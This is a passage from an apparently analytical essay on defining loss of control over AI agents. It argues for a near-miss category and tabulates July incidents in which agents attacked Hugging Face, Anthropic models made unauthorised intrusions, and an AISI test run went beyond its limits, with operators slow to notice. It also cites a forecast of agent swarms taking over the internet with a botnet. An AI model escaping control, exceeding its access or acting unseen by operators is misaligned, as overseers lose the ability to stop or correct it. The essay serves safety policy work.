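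The attack has also made people quicker to suspect AI. After computer failures in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an acquaintance's theory that superintelligence was to blame. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that more ordinary causes emerged, including a router installation and a software bug.

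The same article quotes a forecast that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September. He said that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the internet with a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers. That would easily meet the February definition, but it goes well beyond anything the July agents did. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, though its own models had misbehaved too.

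### Why a recovery can't confirm the strict definitions

If control is lost only when regaining it is impossible, no event that people recover from counts as loss of control. An event that they haven't recovered from can't be classified with certainty either, because someone may find the last copy of an agent next year. The February report's alternative condition is that regaining control is extremely costly. This can be confirmed afterwards, but only if the recovery was that costly, and any less costly recovery is treated as proof that control wasn't lost.

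This doesn't make the strict definitions wrong. A word for disasters that nobody can undo is useful, and the attack on Hugging Face was clearly not one of them. But the strict definitions are of little use for learning from experience.

Suppose agents seriously escape control ten times a year, and each time there is a 1% chance that nobody can ever get it back. The chance of getting through five years without a permanent loss is

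$$0.99^{50}\approx0.61$$

Counting only permanent losses would then most likely give a total of zero. Counting all 50 escapes would show that the world was running this risk ten times a year, but not how likely each escape was to end in permanent loss. By the rule of thumb that applies to the shutdown experiments, 50 recoveries out of 50 are compatible with a chance of permanent loss of up to about 6% each time.

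To narrow that down, investigators would have to find out why each escape ended:

| Incident | Began | Operator found out | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July | 20 July | Most attackers stopped for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | April at the earliest | 24 July | One model stopped itself, and a software registry removed the malicious program |
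| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | A volunteer refused the code, and AISI ended the runs |

Safeguards that the operator had built for the purpose did little to limit the damage. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This is the best argument for a separate category of near misses, which would cover events where a system went beyond its limits in the real world, its operator didn't know or couldn't stop it, and something other than a purpose-built safeguard limited the damage. The incidents in all three rows of the table would qualify, but a chatbot saying something alarming wouldn't.

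A definition of near misses has to count the time between a system leaving its limits and somebody noticing, as well as failed attempts to stop it. A rule requiring companies to report any model that kept running for an hour after someone tried to stop it would not have covered most of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff didn't try to stop it until it was over. The delay before somebody noticed was 12 days for OpenAI and around three months for Anthropic's oldest case.

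The main objection to a near-miss record is that "near" is a matter of opinion. Nobody knows how close the July agents came to something permanent, or whether they would have done anything worse if it had helped their scores. METR's investigation didn't cover that question, although METR thinks such investigations should. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until somebody does one, a near-miss record can list what happened and what stopped it, but any figure for how bad it could have been will be a guess.

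The OECD's monitor of AI events is a partial precedent. It distinguishes incidents from hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. Its entry on the Anthropic cases, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the unauthorised access to a malfunction caused by the misconfigured tests. An AI system wrote the entry, which isn't an official OECD view. The incident and hazard labels depend on whether harm occurred, not on whether anyone was in control. The case of the agent that wrote the email scripts but never ran them would be a hazard, but not a near miss in the sense proposed here, because the agent hadn't yet done anything that anyone needed to stop.
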